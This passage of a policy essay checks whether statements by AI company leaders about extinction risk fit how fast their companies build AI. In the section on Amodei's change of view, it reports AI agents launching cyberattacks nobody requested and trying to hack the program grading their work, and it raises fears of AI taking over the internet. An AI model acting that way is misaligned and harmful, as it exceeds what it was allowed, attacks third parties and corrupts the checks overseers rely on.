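| 25% | 50% | 2.9 years | 4.7 years | 7.4 years |

### Testing Anthropic

Amodei has not published a rate of safety progress, but he wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At 10 percent progress a year, a 25 percent risk would fall only to about 20 percent in two years, which few people would call a great reduction. At 50 percent a year, it would fall to about 6 percent, so the rows for 50 percent fit his words better.

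In those rows, someone who counts only the living should want an extra delay of 1.6 to 4.7 years, while someone who wants to give humanity the best chance of survival should want 6 to 7 years. Amodei hopes for a year or two, which is at the bottom of the first range. His September proposal therefore fits someone who cares about people now alive and accepts the lower estimate of the risk. If he gives much weight to later generations, he needs another reason not to ask for a longer delay.

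Given his expectations about medicine, the proposal looks slightly too short even for people alive today. If people lived to 150, the average person alive today would gain about 80 years, far fewer than Bostrom assumes. With a 25 percent risk and Bostrom's death rate, the best extra delay would then be 3.4 years at the faster rate of safety progress and 6.4 years at the slower one.

Anthropic's own pace departs from the table much more than Amodei's proposal does. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei's main reasons for delaying the next model's training by at least six weeks: improving the security around the finished model and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Those are sensible uses of the time, but a six-week delay matches only the table's first row, which assumes slower safety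 progress than Amodei does. Meanwhile, Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast as before. The company's pace therefore doesn't match its beliefs, unless its rivals' behaviour explains the difference.

Amodei might object to this kind of analysis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejected the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the right choices could make the risks very small. But the timing models don't assume a fixed chance either, and a 25 percent forecast is compatible with his optimism if he expects people to make the wrong choices fairly often.

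Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence doesn't meet that condition, because one can believe that a safe method exists without having found it. But it is hard to see what would meet it, since a researcher can always hope that next year's work will succeed. Amodei doesn't specify a level of risk or a date at which that hope would no longer justify continuing.

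### Did Amodei contradict himself about slowing down?

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Eight months later he wrote that the industry must slow down, which seems to contradict his earlier statement.

Amodei gave two reasons for the change. First, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of the next generation of AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including some on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. In January he had said that stronger measures might become necessary if clearer evidence of imminent danger appeared. His new position follows this condition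 he had set in advance, which is good evidence that he changed his mind honestly.

However, his January argument was mostly about whether a slowdown was possible. He wrote that if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would continue, and nobody could make them stop. Greater danger doesn't give anyone a way to enforce a slowdown. The September plan partly addresses this by starting with steps that don't need China's agreement. His January essay similarly suggested that chip export controls could give democracies a few years to build AI more carefully. In November he still considered a full pause infeasible and undesirable. So he seems to have changed his mind more about how much slowing is necessary than about how much is possible.

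In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the January essay narrows the range of actions people will consider while Anthropic races to superintelligence. The complaint has some merit. Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable self-fulfilling, and the same may be true of the belief that nobody can slow AI down, especially when the head of a leading AI company expresses it. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman supported a slowdown on the day the September essay appeared. Verbal support is easy to give, but Altman gave it much more readily than the January essay would lead one to expect.

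### Testing OpenAI

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but Altman doesn't seem to have published an estimate of that risk. One can still calculate how low the risk at launch would have to be for no extra delay to be the best choice.

| Yearly safety progress | Living people, Bostrom's death rate | Living people, actual death rate | Humanity's survival |
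|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.6% | 6.2% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

If "all of humanity" includes future generations, OpenAI can launch on schedule only if it thinks the risk will be below about 1 percent. If the phrase means people now alive, the limit could be as high as 18.6 percent. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, seems far more worried than the lower limit allows. He expects that humanity would permanently lose control of a superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. Because his warning is conditional, OpenAI could accept it and still expect a low risk at launch, but only if it waits until alignment has improved instead of launching on a fixed schedule.

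OpenAI's latest proposal makes progress conditional, because Altman would relax the limits on superintelligence only as confidence in safety and human capabilities grow. This resembles the launch rule in the timing models. The proposal is consistent with Altman's statement that continuing to build smarter AI is "imperative", since the two apply to different levels of capability. But nobody has set the first limit, so the proposal is compatible with almost any speed of development.

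Altman's older argument for speed is easier to check. In the 2023 essay he suggested that the safest course was to reach advanced AI soon but pass through the final stages slowly, partly because developers would have less unused computing power, so AI couldn't improve in a sudden jump. This is a coherent way to favour both speed and safety. But in January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. If a company wants to reach advanced AI while computing power is scarce, it has a reason not to make it plentiful. OpenAI could reply that it needs the data centres to serve its customers, or that others would build them, but the original argument would still fail.

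OpenAI's charter is another possible mismatch. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Amodei believes AI of roughly this kind may be a year or two away, and Anthropic has by some measures moved ahead, but OpenAI is still competing. OpenAI could say that Anthropic isn't clearly ahead or isn't careful enough, and the charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, so the promise does little to constrain the company.

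In September Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies and had already paused some development, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's position is thus much like Anthropic's. Each would accept a slower pace if the others did, but is moving faster than its stated concern would justify if it had no competitors.

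### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" while remaining optimistic. He argues in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe. In terms of the timing models, this means safety progress speeds up when the risk is high. That could be true, since people took the ozone hole seriously once scientists found it.

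The hope that people will rally against the danger is an odd reason for a company to keep going at full speed, because slowing down is one of the main things people could do if they rallied. If every company relies on the others to respond to the danger, none of them will. Hassabis did say he agreed when Amodei called for a slower pace. He has also called the risk of disaster non-zero, but he has given no number and promised no delay, so there is little in Google DeepMind's position to test. A company can avoid contradicting itself by saying less, so Anthropic's larger number of visible tensions does not prove that its position is the least coherent.

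Musk has put the risk at up to 20 percent. On xAI's behalf, he should therefore want an extra delay of 8 months to 11 years if he counts only living people, or 7 to 29 years if he wants humanity to survive for the long term. The second range is the relevant one for him because he hopes to settle Mars as insurance against extinction.

In July 2025, after xAI released a new model, Musk said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that AI would turn out badly, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". This suggests a different motive. Musk was then 54. In the basic model, a person with about 25 years left and no concern for anyone else should accept a launch at any risk up to 27 percent, if safety work reduces the risk by 10 percent a year. So xAI's speed fits this remark much better than it fits the stated purpose of SpaceX. (Amodei and Altman are in their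 early forties, so the average person's 40 remaining years suit them fairly well.) But one remark is weak evidence of a whole philosophy, and Musk may have meant only that he had given up trying to stop the technology.

### "If we didn't build it, somebody else would"

The companies rely on a single defence for much of the gap between their beliefs and their speed. Amodei wrote in January that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. If he is right, a company's decision to stop would hardly change the launch date and would mainly change who launches.

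Suppose that if one company withdrew, the first launch would come three months later, from a competitor whose system was two percentage points more likely to kill everyone. The delay would lead to about 16 million more deaths, and the extra risk would add 164 million expected deaths among the living. Someone who counts only the living and someone who counts all future generations should both want the company not to withdraw, so we could infer almost nothing about its values from its speed.

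The defence has two weak points. Nearly every company can believe it is safer than its competitors, and they can't all be right. A company in the race may also make everyone else go faster. Amodei accepts this, and in November he acknowledged "a real tension" in Anthropic's strategy of creating a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. The strategy works best for the company in the lead, but being ahead also speeds up the field.

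Suppose the company's presence brings everyone's launch forward by a year, and the lost year of safety work raises the risk from 18 to 20 percent. The earlier launch could save 63 million people, but the higher risk means 164 million more expected deaths. To make up for the difference, the company has to lower the average risk across the industry by about 1.2 percentage points. If it can lower the risk only by launching first, and has a one-in-three chance of doing so, its system's risk must be 3.7 points lower than its competitors'. For someone who also counts a thousand years of future births, it must be 5.9 points lower. A company that also improves other firms' safety practices would need a smaller advantage over them, so the success of the race to the top matters a great deal to Anthropic's case.

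Anthropic has some evidence for that influence. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. But he is describing his own strategy, and nobody seems to have measured how much risk it has removed or how much it has sped up the race. He also says the approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, so Anthropic has to show that the extra influence of leading is worth the extra speed, not just that it is better for a careful company to exist.

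Even if the defence succeeds, it justifies racing only while others race. A company that relies on it should be eager for an agreement that binds everyone and willing to accept inspections to make one possible. Whether it is gives a fairer test of its position than its speed alone. Anthropic has invited outside evaluators to work inside the company and has asked for binding speed limits. OpenAI has said that it would slow down together with others. If either company lobbied against a workable agreement, it could no longer rely on this defence.

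### Caring about both groups

Amodei writes movingly about living patients and also about the survival of the species. There is nothing inconsistent in giving weight to both.

But a mixed view can't justify just any speed. Until the earlier of the two views' best launch dates, waiting improves the outcome on both, so launching sooner isn't best under any weighting. With a 25 percent risk, safety progress of 50 percent a year and Bostrom's death rate, every mixture of the two models gives an extra delay of between 2.9 and 7.4 years. A company with those beliefs can't defend a six-week delay by saying it cares about cancer patients as well as future generations.

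At a 10 percent risk and 10 percent progress, the range is zero to 22 years of extra delay, so almost any speed is coherent. The test is therefore much stricter for people who think safety research works well, because they have the most to gain from waiting.

### Companies are not single agents

People inside the same company often disagree. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger publicly backed Coxon and stayed at Anthropic. Forlini (2026) objects in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon doesn't say what anyone should do about the danger. Some employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also stress the benefits. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs another AI company, wrote that the benefits would be enormous,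 "from curing diseases to understanding the cosmos".

A company with such a range of opinions cannot have a single view of future generations, so it would be unfair to combine Hubinger's estimate of the risk with a sales manager's enthusiasm and call the result hypocrisy. This defence doesn't apply when the same person makes both the statement and the decision. Amodei and Altman have a great deal of influence over when Anthropic and OpenAI train their next models, so it is reasonable to compare what each of them says with what his company does. Both still answer to investors, though, and a chief executive who slowed down too much might lose the job to someone less worried.

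### Benefits for the living, risks for the species

When companies describe the benefits of AI in terms of living patients and the risks in terms of the species, a critic might find it convenient, because cures for people now alive make a strong case for building AI soon, while extinction can sound remote. Extinction would also kill the patients, so the benefits and risks can be compared for living people alone. A 10 to 25 percent risk of extinction means 820 million to 2.05 billion expected deaths among them, as many as die in 13 to 33 years at the 2025 rate. Counting both sides this way weakens the case for speed. An executive who switches between the two groups isn't necessarily hiding anything, but the switch makes it easy for readers to miss how large the risk is to people now alive.

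A company would be inconsistent if it counted the flourishing of future generations among the benefits of AI but didn't count their non-existence among the harms of failure. Altman said in 2023 that he hoped humanity would flourish in the universe. OpenAI is therefore committed to the table's stricter limits, of about 1 percent or less, unless he meant only the part of that future that people now alive will see.

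### Money and permission

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, preparing to go public, and boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. A slowdown then could protect Anthropic's lead. Amodei says a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

The same suspicion applies to Altman, because a company that has fallen behind gains if the leader slows down. A commercial motive could explain both companies' support for pacing, so it doesn't tell us which is sincere. What each has given up is better evidence. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman accepts that a shift towards safety will require some sacrifice, but thinks it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American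 companies are developing AI responsibly. A business has reason to want that confidence whatever its view of extinction. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The six-week delay is a visible example, though a small one for a company that investors might soon value at $2 trillion.

Karpf also asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) would give the decision about pace to a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. A company could coherently go ahead without consent if it openly believed that experts should decide. But Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and OpenAI says that democratic processes should decide the pace. Both companies are moving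 faster than any such process, so here too they rely on the claim that their rivals leave them no choice.

An assembly would need to know how likely each company thinks extinction is if it launches on its planned date, how much another year of work would lower that risk, and how long the company would wait if its rivals waited too. None of the four companies seems to have published all three figures.
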